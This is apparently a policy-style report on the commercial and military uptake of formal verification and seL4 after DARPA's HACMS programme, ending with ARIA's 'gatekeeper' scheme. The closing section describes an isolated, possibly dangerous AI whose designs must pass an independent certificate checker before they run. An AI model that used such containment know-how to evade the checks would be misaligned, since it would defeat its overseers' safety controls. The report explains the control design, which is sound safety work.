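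Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the Army's development of trucks that follow a lead vehicle would not pass directly into an acquisition programme. The Army instead invited new proposals, starting with up to six converted vehicles. The lack of a sale is therefore weak evidence about proofs in particular, since the trucks they would have protected were also slow to enter service.

Satellites look more promising. The Air Force Research Laboratory and MIT Lincoln Laboratory have created Cyber-Hardened Satellite Software, a platform whose operating system runs on seL4. The engineering company DornerWorks was scheduled to give a talk about it at the seL4 Summit (2026) in September. The developers call it "mission-agnostic", meaning they did not build it for one particular spacecraft. The Air Force laboratory appears to be a second research sponsor, and a sale would need an office that launches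 and operates satellites to pay for the software.

### The Navy contract

In April 2017, the month of the final HACMS demonstration, Rockwell Collins announced a contract to apply the programme's methods in support of US Navy programmes. The customer was DARPA rather than the Navy, according to Shephard Media's *Rockwell Collins selected for cybersecurity work*. Defense Daily reported that the contract would run until March 2018 and that its value was undisclosed.

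Neither report names a ship, aircraft or weapon. The Navy may have contributed staff or access to equipment, but the contract shows only that DARPA wanted the Navy to use the technology, not that the Navy spent its own money on it.

### CASE and PROVERS

DARPA kept funding the same line of research. It lists ten related programmes, including two led in part by the old HACMS aircraft team from Rockwell Collins, which had by then become Collins Aerospace.

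HACMS had mostly rebuilt existing vehicles, whereas Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE) aimed to help engineers design security into a system from the start. One lesson of HACMS was that developing a program and its proof together is easier than verifying old code, which specialists have to dig through to work out what it should do.

CASE also dealt with a gap HACMS had left in the proofs of how an seL4 system starts up. The seL4 Foundation's *Thank you Collins, Bronze sponsor of the seL4 Summit 2025* credits CASE with a framework for verified start-up and configuration. Collins gave the final demonstration at its customer centre in Huntsville, Alabama, a sensible place to look for buyers because the Army manages many of its aircraft and missile programmes there.

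PROVERS, a later programme, is about keeping proofs up to date. The proof of seL4 runs to about 480,000 lines, nearly 50 times as many as the kernel. A change to the code can break part of the proof, and a specialist then has to repair it. On its *PROVERS* page, DARPA calls the skill of building and maintaining proofs "proof engineering". Military equipment stays in service for decades, so a buyer would have to pay for these repairs repeatedly.

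Collins leads a PROVERS project called INSPECTA, whose aim is to let ordinary product engineers do this work. The plan that Cofer (2024), in *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)*, set out works roughly as follows:

1. An engineer changes the model of the system's architecture and saves it to the team's shared repository.
2. AGREE, the contract checker from HACMS, runs automatically and emails the engineer if a contract no longer holds.
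3. A tool called HAMR generates the code that connects the components and configures seL4.
4. The engineer writes the components in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, and a tool called Verus checks them against their specifications.

Proofcraft, a company that specialises in proofs about the seL4 kernel, is trying to make the kernel's proof easier to reuse. It plans to prove the kernel once under stated conditions, so that a program can check whether a new hardware platform meets those conditions. This might have helped HACMS, whose aircraft flew versions of seL4 without the full set of proofs.

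INSPECTA also has a real product to protect, Collins's RapidEdge software. It runs on the mission computers of small drones and lets several drones carry out a mission with little help from an operator. The intended user is the Army's Launched Effects programme, which covers small drones fired from tubes. DornerWorks built a separate, unrestricted test platform for the whole team. The platform was based on an earlier Army SBIR project, so public research money had also paid for part of the groundwork.

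### What INSPECTA measured

The first result came in September 2025, when Cofer (2025) reported in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* that RapidEdge had run without modification in a virtual machine on seL4. It completed a surveillance mission with several drones in a simulation connected to a real processor board. The simulated flight matched what the team had seen in an earlier flight demonstration.

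This was easier than flying with the whole system on seL4. The team used a development board because it expected the drone's hardware to change. RapidEdge needs several processor cores, but seL4's multicore support was unfinished, so two of the applications ran elsewhere in the simulation. Cofer does not report any red-team attack.

The result roughly matches the first step of the cyber-retrofit, with all the old software still in one compartment. The new design gave attackers fewer ways in because it exposed only one interface. Collins planned to add a firewall, a behaviour monitor and a separate compartment for new functions. Boeing's helicopter had gone much further by 2015, but it was a demonstration vehicle, whereas RapidEdge is part of a product line.

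In May 2026, Tahat, Hardin and colleagues reported a second result in *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*. They tested an AI assistant for the INSPECTA tools on the Isolette, an incubator used as an example in a US aviation handbook on writing requirements. The assistant had to turn the English requirements into formal contracts and then produce code that satisfied them.

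Some requirements are easy to translate into contracts. If the incubator must switch on the heater when the air is too cold, the contract needs an assumption about the temperature and a guarantee about the heater. But if the heater setting "shall not be changed" while the temperature is in the desired range, the contract must also record the previous setting. The researchers gave the assistant rules for such cases. When the proof tools rejected its work, it tried again using their error reports.

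A general coding assistant working without the rules ran for 33 minutes and read about 19 million tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, but did not finish any block of contracts. The new assistant, which had the rules, read 4.9 million tokens and produced more than 40 contracts in 25 minutes, and the tools verified all of the work. In a separate test, it repaired about 17 errors in the application code and passed every check in under 20 minutes, with a person giving only high-level approval.

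The rules may not account for all of the improvement, because the second run also used a newer AI model. The researchers drew their rules from a worked example, the Isolette, and also used it as the benchmark, so the assistant may do less well on an unfamiliar system. They planned to try the assistant next on the DornerWorks drone platform, and to support Rust code running on seL4.

Neither result shows whether ordinary engineers can keep a proof up to date. The INSPECTA plan includes changing the team's requirements to test how well the tools handle the changes. The most useful figure for a buyer would be how often the engineers had to call a specialist.

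Collins shows that a large contractor can build this skill. But the HACMS managers expected contractors to learn it to win military orders, and Collins has learned it mostly on DARPA research contracts. The company has also sponsored the seL4 Summit every year since 2023, presumably with its own money, though a bronze sponsorship is a small sum for an aerospace company.

### The capstone

DARPA launched the Resilient Software Systems Capstone in 2024 to put its tools on equipment the armed services already operate. Each project lasts about 24 months and is meant to measure the cost, time and expertise required and the gain in security. The projects are "jointly funded", according to DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* page, so the Air Force's work on the MQ-9 Reaper is a trial that it partly pays for. DARPA has not published the split.

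The Reaper's software already exists, so engineers are to use tools that derive models from its code, check those models for unsafe behaviour and produce evidence for security and airworthiness approvals. DARPA says testing can take 12 to 18 months in a typical software upgrade for an older weapon system, and it hopes to find more faults earlier. It has not said publicly which parts of the Reaper's software will change.

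The Air Force chose the MQ-9 partly because it expected fewer technical and cultural obstacles than with other aircraft. That makes sense for a first attempt, but a good result might not carry over to an aircraft with harder code or less willing staff.

In June 2025 Fisher expected projects with the Army, the Navy and NASA (standing in for the Space Force) to start within a month or two, according to Breaking Defense's *DARPA aims to make defense firms ‘much, much harder’ to hack* (2025). *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025) reported that by September the Army was considering a whole acquisition line instead of a single platform. If the Army paid for this itself, that would be much closer to the large orders the HACMS managers had hoped for.

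The capstone page lists no results or purchases. It is too early to call this a failure, because a two-year project that began in mid-2025 would finish in mid-2027, and Shull gives 2025 to 2028 for the capstones as a whole.

DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) reports that the Air Force lost dozens of Reapers in the war with Iran and, in September 2026, wanted to field a cheaper successor in large numbers much sooner than planned. Engineers could write a new drone's software and its proofs together, but a rush to build a cheap one gives bidders a reason to leave the proofs out. If the Air Force asks for the capstone tools in the successor's contracts and pays for them, DARPA will have created a customer.

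DARPA also announced a smaller scheme, the Resilient Software Systems Accelerator, at an event in June 2025. According to DARPA's *Ushering in the new era of cyber resilience* (2025), the event brought together more than 300 people "to kickstart a new market for formal methods". Eight years after HACMS, DARPA was still trying to get that market started.

In each 18-month accelerator project, a red team assesses a defence system, engineers apply the tools, and a second assessment measures the difference. DARPA's descriptions differ on who gets the seed money. The article says defence companies, while DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Accelerator* page says the tool developers who work with them. The money would subsidise customers in the first case and suppliers in the second. Either way, the useful evidence will be whether the defence companies keep using the tools after the money ends.

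### Purchases that nobody has named

In a May 2026 presentation, Shull reported "over 20 successful transitions" to acquisition programmes, which buy equipment for the armed services. If those programmes paid, this would be the best evidence of demand in the military record. But Shull named none of them and gave no amounts, and the figure covers DARPA's formal methods tools in general, not just those from HACMS.

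The presentation also mentions a 2025 assessment in which the Pentagon's acquisition office reviewed the acquisition of a product that used formal methods and found benefits for cost, quality and schedule. Shull gives no figures for these benefits either.

Albon reported in 2025 that some of the tools had reached programmes of record, which have an established place in the defence budget, "but adoption has been limited". DARPA names two civilian users, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the National Archives. Their tools came from later DARPA programmes on reading files safely and patching old software, and DARPA does not say whether either user paid for them.

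Mills and colleagues call the joint successes of DARPA and the Army "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services". All three worked with DARPA's leadership, so they had little reason to play down its achievements. One of their examples is a 2024 DARPA test on the MRZR, a light military vehicle. A red team that had broken into the vehicle still could not make it do anything the operator had not approved. The article mentions no purchase order that followed.

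### Why the tools were still waiting

In 2025 DARPA called for "rapid action" to adopt tools that it said were already available. Fisher described them as "tried-and-true" and accused the defence industry of "choosing to leave the doors open".

Some officials may not have known about the tools. In July 2024 the Army secretary, Christine Wormuth, flew in a self-flying Black Hawk helicopter and then asked how to stop enemies from hacking such aircraft. According to Mills and colleagues, DARPA's director answered by describing HACMS, which had ended seven years earlier. More publicity might help, but lack of awareness cannot explain the difficulties of companies that already know the tools well.

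A shortage of skills and tools is a stronger explanation. Cofer said in a 2024 presentation that defence contractors find specialists hard to recruit and the tools fragile and awkward to fit into their usual work. Tahat and colleagues add that too few commercially licensed and supported tools exist. A company that must maintain a drone for 20 years needs a supplier it can call when something breaks, but that supplier needs paying customers to survive. Fisher's description "tried-and-true" may fit seL4 itself, but it does not yet seem to fit the tools other people would need to build on it.

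A proof reduces testing costs only if the officials who certify a system accept it in place of some tests. Otherwise, the programme pays for both the proof and the full set of tests. The capstone projects should show how much time the tools save.

Contractors may also have little to gain. A company has less reason to prevent an attack if it does not pay for the repairs, and might even be paid to make them. Cofer contrasts contractors, for whom adoption is risky, with large technology companies, which adopt formal methods when they expect to profit. Cofer's abstract in CAV's *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)* (2026) still describes barriers for defence companies, while "big tech" companies were using the methods at scale.

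A programme office can struggle to pay for verification even when it would save the government money. If an office spent $5m this year on verifying a drone's radio software and saved $2m a year on testing and repairs for five years, the government would save $5m overall. But the office would have to cut something else this year, and its manager might have left before the savings arrived. Defence officials call the gap between research funding and a programme's own budget the "valley of death".

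Oren Edwards, a chief engineer responsible for the MQ-9, thinks officials exaggerate the investment needed to get across it. Shull likewise calls the belief that formal methods are prohibitively expensive a misconception. They may be right, but the capstone is partly meant to find out what the tools cost, so the Pentagon does not yet have the figures to know.

Many programmes also have problems that are cheaper to fix and should come first. Cofer quotes a government audit in which testers took control of weapon systems with fairly simple techniques, partly because of poor passwords and unencrypted communications, neither of which a proof about the kernel would have fixed. He also quotes a Pentagon testing report which found that commanders seldom allow realistic cyberattacks in exercises, which gives them false confidence. Officers who have never lost a drone to a hacker may prefer to spend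 the money on something else.

The capstone addresses these obstacles more directly than another test flight would, because it measures what adoption costs. DARPA has also begun to consider less demanding products. Its *RFI* (2026), issued in May, asked for ways to match the level of assurance to each system's needs and budget.

Sorted by payer, the government follow-ons look like this:

| Follow-on | Payer | Type of money | Status |
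|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS transition studies | DARPA | Research, with some trials | Finished; no resulting system in service named |
| Work for US Navy programmes | DARPA | Research contract | Due to end in March 2018; no Navy purchase named |
| CASE | DARPA | Research | Finished; tools reused in INSPECTA |
| PROVERS, including INSPECTA | DARPA | Research, with a trial in simulation | Under way in 2026 |
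| MRZR security test | DARPA, with the Army taking part | Trial on a real vehicle | Done in 2024; no order named |
| Cyber-Hardened Satellite Software | Apparently the Air Force's research laboratory | Research | In development in 2026; no satellite named |
| Capstone on the MQ-9 | DARPA and the Air Force | Trial on equipment in service | Due to finish around mid-2027 |
| Capstones with the Army, Navy and NASA | DARPA and each partner | Trials on equipment in service | Expected to start in 2025; no results published |
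| Accelerator | DARPA | Seed funding for trials | Announced in June 2025; no results published |
| "Over 20 transitions" | Not stated | Possibly purchases for service | Programmes and amounts not named |

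## Commercial use of seL4 and the HACMS tools

The best evidence that seL4 has users outside government is NIO, a Chinese electric car maker, which began shipping it to ordinary drivers in September 2024. The other companies that sell seL4 products are much smaller, and several depend on defence work. Even where a company has spent its own money, HACMS may not be the reason, because seL4 is older than the programme.

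### What HACMS built and what it publicised

HACMS paid for the Ivory language, the Trusted Build generator and work on the AGREE contract checker. It also paid the seL4 group to write eChronos, a small operating system for microcontrollers without memory protection. eChronos ran on the quadcopter's flight computer. Trustworthy Systems lists drivers and virtual machine support among the group's other HACMS work. A company that adopted any of these would benefit directly from DARPA's funding.

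There is little sign of a market for the programming tools. When Galois described the legacy of HACMS after DARPA's award in 2023, it named two companies it had spun out, Tangram Flex and ExistX, but no customers for Ivory. It called the programme's technology a catalyst for both companies, which does not mean that either sells HACMS tools. Tangram Flex makes software for connecting the parts of military systems, so its customers are mostly in defence too.

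It is harder to tell why companies adopted seL4. They may have done so because of the 2009 proof, because it became free to use in July 2014, or because DARPA put it on a helicopter. All three came before the first commercial products, so the dates alone don't show which of them led to adoption.

Dhammika Elkaduwe, who now works on NIO's operating system, and David Cock of the Swiss start-up Neutrality co-wrote the original 2009 paper on the seL4 proof. Their expertise comes from the Australian research that preceded HACMS. Three of the specialists at Kry10, which sells an operating system built on seL4, had worked on the HACMS aircraft project, as had June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who later helped found Proofcraft. DARPA therefore helped pay some of the people who later built commercial suppliers, at a time when seL4 had few other sources of income.

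HACMS also gave suppliers a demonstration to show customers. In 2023 the engineering company DornerWorks advertised an appearance at a US Army aviation event with a "Collins HACMS demo", in which seL4 protected a simulated mapping application. DornerWorks' *High Assurance Containers Integration with seL4 Virtualization* (2023) made this pitch to defence and aerospace engineers six years after the programme ended.

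### NIO's cars

NIO began in 2021 with two or three engineers building a prototype on seL4. By 2024 about 40 people were working on the resulting system, SkyOS-M, according to *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles* (Qu, 2024). The first car to use it was the L60, from NIO's family brand ONVO. SkyOS-M handled "body control", which usually covers functions such as locks, lights and windows. NIO hoped to extend it to automated driving.

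The number of cars with seL4 is hard to establish because SkyOS comprises four kernels for different jobs and a hypervisor, the layer that hosts virtual machines. NIO labels SkyOS-M and the hypervisor as seL4-based. Qu's figure of more than 600,000 vehicles with SkyOS includes cars that had only the other kernels, which NIO had been shipping since 2022.

Deliveries give a rough range for the number of cars running seL4. ONVO delivered 108,000 cars in 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Onvo, How Will It Support NIO's Second Half?*, and NIO (2026) reported another 61,428 in the first eight months of 2026. If all of them use SkyOS-M, that is about 169,000 cars. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the kernel has also reached various updated models. The whole NIO group delivered about 589,000 cars over the same 20 months, so the true figure is probably between 169,000 and 589,000.

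NIO said it wrote its own operating system to be independent of suppliers. Wang Qiyan, who led the work, described a 2020 fault in a European company's communication module in an interview with the Chinese news site 36Kr, published in translation by KrASIA. NIO could tell that something was wrong but could not inspect the module, and its chief executive had to telephone the supplier's chief executive. Wang thought NIO could have fixed the fault in two days if the code had been its own. An open-source kernel suits a company with that worry, even if the kernel has no proof. Qu lists formal verification among seL4's attractions, so the proof probably helped, but neither account mentions a DARPA demonstration as a reason.

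The cars do not run a fully verified kernel. seL4's proofs cover a kernel on a single processor core, but NIO's engineers describe using several, with a lock that lets only one core into the kernel at a time. While one core holds the lock, no other can change the kernel's data, so the single-core reasoning should still apply, but only if the lock works.

Shen, Elkaduwe and Swamy (2024), in *Bridging Academia and Industry*, report that NIO's tests of the whole system uncovered around 3,000 defects. Only two were in the kernel, one involving the lock and the other the signals that cores use to interrupt each other, and neither part had a proof. This is good evidence for the quality of the verified code, even allowing for the kernel's small size and age. It also shows how little of a car's software a verified kernel covers. NIO relied on testing for everything it built on top, which the presentation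 covers on a slide headed "No Formal Verification Yet". It ran about 4,500 tests in an hour on each proposed change, and more than 6,000 tests every night.

Most of the work was also outside the kernel. Shen and colleagues estimate that turning a prototype into a product was at least ten times harder than building the prototype. They had to write servers for files, networks and devices, then imitate enough of Linux for other teams to reuse their programs. If 40 people worked on SkyOS-M from 2022 to 2024, it took 80 person-years, about seven times the effort of the original proof. SkyOS as a whole took more than 23,000 person-months, or about 1,900 person-years, according to 42how's *NIO's SkyOS* (2025).

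NIO comes close to showing all four signs of demand. It spent its own money, extended seL4 to more models after the first, and sells to people with no connection to the military. But seL4 is free, so NIO did not become a paying customer of the people who maintain the proofs. It did contribute as a premium member of the seL4 Foundation, and it sponsored the annual seL4 summit and LionsOS, the Sydney group's operating system for seL4. Trustworthy Systems now describes NIO's support for LionsOS in the past tense.

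NIO's engineers put a verified multicore kernel on a wish list. The likely alternative is a multikernel, which runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core so that the cores don't share a lock. Heiser reports that a German government agency, the Cyberagentur, is paying for the proof. NIO can therefore wait for someone else to fund a proof it wants, as supporters of public funding would expect.

### Apple's unconfirmed kernel

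Apple might be a far larger user than NIO. It joined the seL4 Foundation in April 2024 (seL4 Foundation, 2024). Brecknell, in *Next summit will be in Vancouver! Meet its co-chairs*, describes one of the 2026 organisers as an Apple engineer in Sydney who works on "L4 microkernels", the wider family that includes seL4.

Recent Apple devices run a second kernel, cL4, alongside the main one. It manages "exclaves", isolated compartments for sensitive services that the main kernel can reach only through defined interfaces. Recon's *Beyond XNU* (2026) describes exclaves on iOS and macOS. If cL4 came from seL4, seL4 technology would already be in a very large number of phones and computers.

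The evidence that Apple's Secure Kernel derives from seL4 is indirect. Claburn reports that the researcher Random Augustine found a version label that might refer to an older, unverified L4 kernel, but also message formats that looked more like seL4's. Apple keeps the code closed, and Antid0te's *Is the Secure Kernel really secure?* notes that little is publicly known about it. Even if the kernel derives directly from seL4, the proofs would not cover any code Apple had changed unless Apple repaired them.

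Mass adoption of an L4 kernel would not necessarily show demand for proofs. OKL4, an earlier L4 kernel from a company that Gernot Heiser co-founded, shipped on billions of mobile chips without a proof. Phone makers wanted a small, fast kernel that could keep programs apart, and testing was evidently good enough for them.

### Smaller suppliers

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* names four other companies with products on sale or in development:

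| Company | Product | Main users or intended users | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DornerWorks | VM Composer, a drag-and-drop tool for designing seL4 systems | Defence and aerospace engineers | On sale |
| Kry10 | KOS, an operating system for connected devices | Government and commercial partners | On sale |
| MEP | SureVoice Solid, part of a voice communication system | Air traffic and maritime controllers | On sale |
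| Neutrality | Atoll, a hypervisor for data centres | Organisations that expect well-funded attackers | In development |

The Foundation says its list omits many products that cannot be made public. The list gives no sales figures and does not specify which version of the kernel each product uses, which matters because the proofs depend on the configuration. According to Heiser, the version that guarantees processor time to urgent tasks had no complete proof in March 2026, though the researchers expected to finish one in 2027.

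MEP's product looks most like the civilian use the HACMS managers wanted. Controllers need to reach pilots and ships' captains at any hour, and MEP chose seL4 so that a fault in one function would not stop the others from working. The buyers may often be public bodies, but they buy it for daily use.

DornerWorks relies more on the military. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) describes the company's work on satellite software under a second-phase SBIR award and its plan to demonstrate seL4 on a modified Throwbot 3, a small robot that soldiers and police throw into buildings. The software is meant to protect the robot's data and controls if an enemy picks it up. The talk was to be a demonstration, not a report on robots already sold.

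One DornerWorks project shows what a modest commercial proof might look like. Galois had to verify an Ethernet driver, the program that operates a network connection, for a system already in use. There was no time or budget for a new driver, so Galois proved properties of the existing one with CN, a University of Cambridge tool that had matured during DARPA's PROVERS programme. Its engineers replaced the calls to seL4 with simple stand-ins, which kept the job small but meant the proof did not cover the driver's connection to the kernel. The abstract does not name the end customer, so the work could be a private sale or another defence contract.

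Kry10's chief scientist, Martin Dehnel-Wild, blames the field for much of its slow progress, citing exaggerated promises, tools that are painful to use and a habit of keeping its work in the laboratory. The company has written a safety manual to help customers get their products certified. The manual uses the example of a machine that must stop when someone comes too close. The proof would help show that a fault in the rest of the software cannot disable the stopping mechanism, but a regulator would still have to approve the finished machine.

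The skills seL4 requires also limit its market. Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes" because it provides no files, networking or device drivers. He writes that most successful products came from close work with seL4's creators or from companies that hired several graduates of the University of New South Wales (UNSW). An ordinary manufacturer cannot easily do either.

Ready-made operating systems such as KOS and LionsOS should reduce this problem. LionsOS builds its services from small, separate modules. A second-year student wrote its driver for one Ethernet controller, which has 569 lines of code, compared with 4,775 in Linux. If ordinary engineers can work with such modules, companies that could not recruit specialists may start to buy. Heiser expects the proofs about LionsOS itself in 2027.

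### Projects that ended

DornerWorks, Ghost Locomotion, HENSOLDT Cyber and Cog Systems helped found the seL4 Foundation in 2020. Of the four, only DornerWorks was still selling seL4 products as an independent company in 2026.

The seL4 Foundation hoped that Ghost, a Californian start-up developing self-driving cars, would put "the first formally proven safety-critical system on the road". The company, by then called Ghost Autonomy, closed in April 2024, saying that its path to profit was uncertain. Much richer companies have also failed at self-driving cars, so its failure is weak evidence against the commercial value of proofs. But when Ghost closed, seL4 lost one of the two businesses that FST Media had described in 2020 as its major international adopters.

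The other was HENSOLDT Cyber, near Munich. It built TRENTOS, an operating system based on seL4, and paired it with its own processor. Unlike NIO, it worked on extending the proofs. HENSOLDT's *Extended Trustworthiness through binary verification of seL4® microkernel on RISC-V® processor architecture* (2021) announced a tool, developed with CSIRO, to check that the kernel's machine code on RISC-V processors matched its source code. The company later promoted its products for satellites and their ground stations, and reported "strong demand" there.

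The defence manufacturer HENSOLDT began treating HENSOLDT Cyber as a full subsidiary in its accounts in June 2021. HENSOLDT Cyber still existed at the end of 2023, but its annual accounts, *Jahresabschluss zum 31. Dezember 2023*, show fixed assets of only €321,015, down from €367,908 a year earlier. Chip designers can outsource manufacturing, so low assets do not prove that sales were poor. The company's TRENTOS was the first product the seL4 Foundation endorsed, but it is missing from the Foundation's current examples, so it is hard to count HENSOLDT Cyber as a continuing success.

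The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that Riverside Research bought Cog Systems in 2025 and continued its seL4 work. Riverside is a non-profit organisation that works for the US military and intelligence agencies, so it depends on public customers.

Google had no such financial constraints. *Announcing KataOS and Sparrow* (2022) introduced KataOS, Google's operating system for small devices that run machine learning, such as those that process sounds or images in the home. Google built it on seL4 because of the kernel's proofs, published part of the code and invited others to join. The first version ran only in simulation. By November 2024 the main repositories on the GitHub page of AmbiML, the team responsible, were labelled "Public archive", which makes them read-only unless they are reopened. Google may have reused the ideas privately, but it did not turn the public project into a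 product.

### Who paid after CSIRO withdrew

In May 2021, the seL4 research group lost its main sponsor when CSIRO, the Australian science agency, decided to disband it. This tested the view that research grants keep suppliers alive. CSIRO had launched the Foundation only a year earlier to give the kernel what CSIRO's *seL4 developers create open source foundation* called a "sustainable, long-term trajectory". CSIRO argued that seL4 was mature and had enough support elsewhere, and it wanted to put more money into artificial intelligence.

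If companies had depended on the research by then, they might have taken over its funding, but they covered only a small part. UNSW took in the group, and some of its members founded Proofcraft to sell proof work. By 2026, three governments had replaced the one that previously funded the research. Heiser named the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and DARPA as supporters of seL4's verification, with Germany's Cyberagentur paying for the multikernel and for proofs about LionsOS.

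The British centre appears to be more than a sponsor. It began examining seL4 in 2016 and has since helped build products and systems with it. Such systems could count as purchases if the centre or other departments use them in their own work, but the public summary of its ten years with the kernel gives no amounts.

Private money helps fund work on the proofs through the Foundation's membership fees. The Foundation has paid the engineering firm Colias Group to restore and extend the tools that check seL4's machine code against its source code. Its members include NIO, Apple and small companies such as the Swiss firm Gapfruit, which supplies software for industrial controls and energy systems. Membership is a sign of interest, but a company can join before it has anything to sell.

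The proofs have continued to improve under this arrangement. At the 2026 summit, Proofcraft reported that it had extended the kernel's security proofs to 64-bit ARM processors, including the feature that hosts virtual machines. HACMS had flown an ARM version with that feature in 2017, before the equivalent proofs existed. Commercial products can now benefit from the new proofs, but these came nine years after that flight, and the published list of funders suggests that governments paid for most of the work.

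CSIRO was right that other organisations would support seL4. Its claim that the technology was mature was more doubtful, because carmakers were using multicore processors and the proofs covered only a single core.

### Medical devices and other missing products

During HACMS, Trustworthy Systems named five areas that might benefit from its work: civilian aircraft, implanted medical devices, cars and other transport, robots, and industrial plants. When the seL4 Foundation began, iTnews' *Data61, Linux Foundation launch seL4 open source foundation* reported that the Linux Foundation hoped seL4 would help to protect medical devices.

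Cars are the only one of the five with confirmed mass production. MEP's system helps controllers talk to aircraft but is not carried on board. The Throwbot is a demonstration for police and military users. In industry, the group developed the Laot device with utilities to shield old control systems from the internet, and the Swiss engineering company ABB has evaluated seL4 for power and transport equipment. The Foundation's list still included no medical device more than six years after the Linux Foundation expressed its hope, though an undisclosed one could exist.

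Medical products take years to develop and approve, so one that a company began after the Foundation's launch in April 2020 could still be in development or awaiting approval.

The kernel solves only part of a device maker's problem. *The seL4 Microkernel* (2024), a conference paper on military ground vehicles, says that seL4 lacks functions most developers consider necessary, and that proving the added code correct can cost too much. A pump maker would have to add that code, specify a safe dose and convince a medical regulator.

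### The market that rivals kept

Manufacturers have bought large numbers of operating systems for critical equipment, mostly ones without proofs. More than 275 million cars use BlackBerry's QNX, a microkernel system, according to a Fraunhofer researcher's abstract for the 2026 seL4 summit. The estimated 169,000 to 589,000 NIO cars that use seL4 equal 0.06% to 0.2% of that number. QNX had a long head start, so the comparison understates seL4's recent progress, but QNX's sales show that carmakers were willing to pay for a kernel that keeps programs apart.

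QNX earned BlackBerry about $236m in the year to February 2025. Aptiv, a car parts supplier, bought Wind River, which makes VxWorks, for $3.5bn in 2022. Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY has long been used in military aircraft, and one version received a Common Criteria certificate at the second-highest level in 2008. These companies offer drivers, documents for regulators and support when a product fails. Customers stayed with them even though, as Heiser notes, outsiders have found critical vulnerabilities in systems based on QNX and INTEGRITY.

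Safety certificates help to explain why. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, reserves its strictest level, ASIL-D, for functions whose failure could kill. AutoTechInsight's *Momenta and Xheart select QNX OS for Safety for autonomous driving platform* reports that two companies chose a QNX product certified to that level. Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, wrote its own kernel and obtained the same certification in April 2026, after assessors examined the kernel's design, coding standards, tests and development process (Internet Info Agency, 2026). In 2024, NIO still listed safety certification for its core services as future work. A proof may make certification easier, but carmakers can already buy a certified product from QNX.

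The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2024) argued that a few companies monopolise this field because it is so hard to enter, which makes an open-source alternative valuable. NIO's experience supports this argument, and also suggests that seL4 is most competitive among companies with enough engineers to build the rest of the operating system themselves.

The organisers of a panel at the 2026 summit described a deadlock in which investors wait for a market before improving the tools, the market depends on authorities requiring proofs, and authorities wait for better tools. European product rules may ease this deadlock slightly. ABB's interest in seL4 comes partly from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to keep updating products that may stay in service for decades. If seL4 separates the safety functions from everything else, ABB could update the rest without recertifying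 the whole system.

June Andronick has also persuaded the drafters of the Act's standard for operating systems to accept three additions on formal verification, covering correctness, integrity and confidentiality. Without them, the maker of a verified kernel would still have had to supply weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors. The standard was not final in September 2026. Andronick says proofs would join a list of measures against particular risks. This would give seL4 suppliers credit for work they have already done, but would not necessarily require their rivals to do the same.

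## What ARIA's cyber-physical track tested before it was cut short

seL4's developers had a finished kernel long before they had many customers. ARIA tried to start with the customers. Its cyber-physical track paid nine teams to find out what the operators of power grids, drug supply chains and other physical systems needed, while other researchers built the tools to supply it. A few teams would then have built products, but ARIA cancelled that phase in 2026. The track produced some knowledge of where guaranteed-safe AI might be useful, but hardly any public evidence of what anyone would pay for it.

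### How a gatekeeper works

The programme started from the idea that very capable AI could run some physical systems better than people do, if only operators could trust it. ARIA (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" that would keep such an AI within agreed limits for one particular job, such as balancing a grid or improving a clinical trial. In April 2025 ARIA described the process in more detail. In outline, it has four steps:

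1. People who know the industry, helped by AI assistants, write a mathematical model of how the system behaves and how uncertain that behaviour is. ARIA calls this a world model.
2. They write a specification that defines harm and sets the highest acceptable probability of it.
3. A very capable AI, which engineers keep isolated, designs a controller for the job. It also produces a certificate, a proof that the controller meets the specification if the world model is right.
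4. A separate program checks the certificate. If the check succeeds, the controller can run. If it fails, a backup controller takes over, which performs less well but is safe in a wider range of situations.

The AI in the third step may be too dangerous to run a grid, so the operator never connects it to one. The operator receives only the controller, which does a single job.

A hypothetical region has two large generators that supply 300 MW each. In the world model, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping unexpectedly in any hour, independently of the other. The specification limits the chance of a blackout in any hour to 10 in a million. The operator currently pays £3,000 an hour to keep gas plants ready to supply 600 MW, enough to replace both generators.

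The AI designs a cheaper controller. It stands the gas plants down and pays the owners of plugged-in electric cars £1,000 an hour to keep 300 MW of battery power ready. A blackout can then happen in two ways:

- Both generators stop, and the batteries can replace only one. The chance of this is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million.
- At least one generator stops and the batteries fail to respond. The chance that at least one stops is no more than 2 in 1,000. If the batteries fail 1 time in 500, the chance of both events is no more than 2/1,000 × 1/500, or 4 in a million.

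The total is at most 5 in a million, which is within the limit. The certificate sets out this reasoning in a form that a small program can check line by line, so the operator does not have to trust the AI that wrote it. If the AI had omitted the case in which both generators stop, the checker would have rejected the certificate.

On a bank holiday, when fewer drivers plug in their cars, the batteries might fail 1 time in 50. The second figure then rises to 40 in a million and the total to 41, so the gatekeeper rejects the plan and switches to the backup controller, which here is the old method, with the gas plants running. That costs more, but in the model it keeps the power on however many cars are plugged in.

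If the cheaper plan passes in 80% of the hours in a year, the operator saves £2,000 in each of about 7,000 hours, or £14m in total.

A real grid has too many combinations of events to list by hand, so the plan relied on AI to help write the models and find the proofs. ARIA wanted guarantees for limited periods, like the hour in this example. A guarantee for a whole year would be much harder to give, because nobody knows how many cars will be plugged in on a given evening next March. The certificate also cannot show that the world model is right, and this model would be badly wrong if a storm stopped both generators at once.

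### What the guarantee itself is worth

ARIA set up the cyber-physical track to challenge the claim that "guaranteed safe AI will provide no additional economic value ...". A large saving alone would not refute this claim, because an ordinary AI system might also suggest using car batteries. The certificate adds no value if the operator would accept that plan without it, but it could be worth almost the full £14m if the operator would refuse any uncertified plan.

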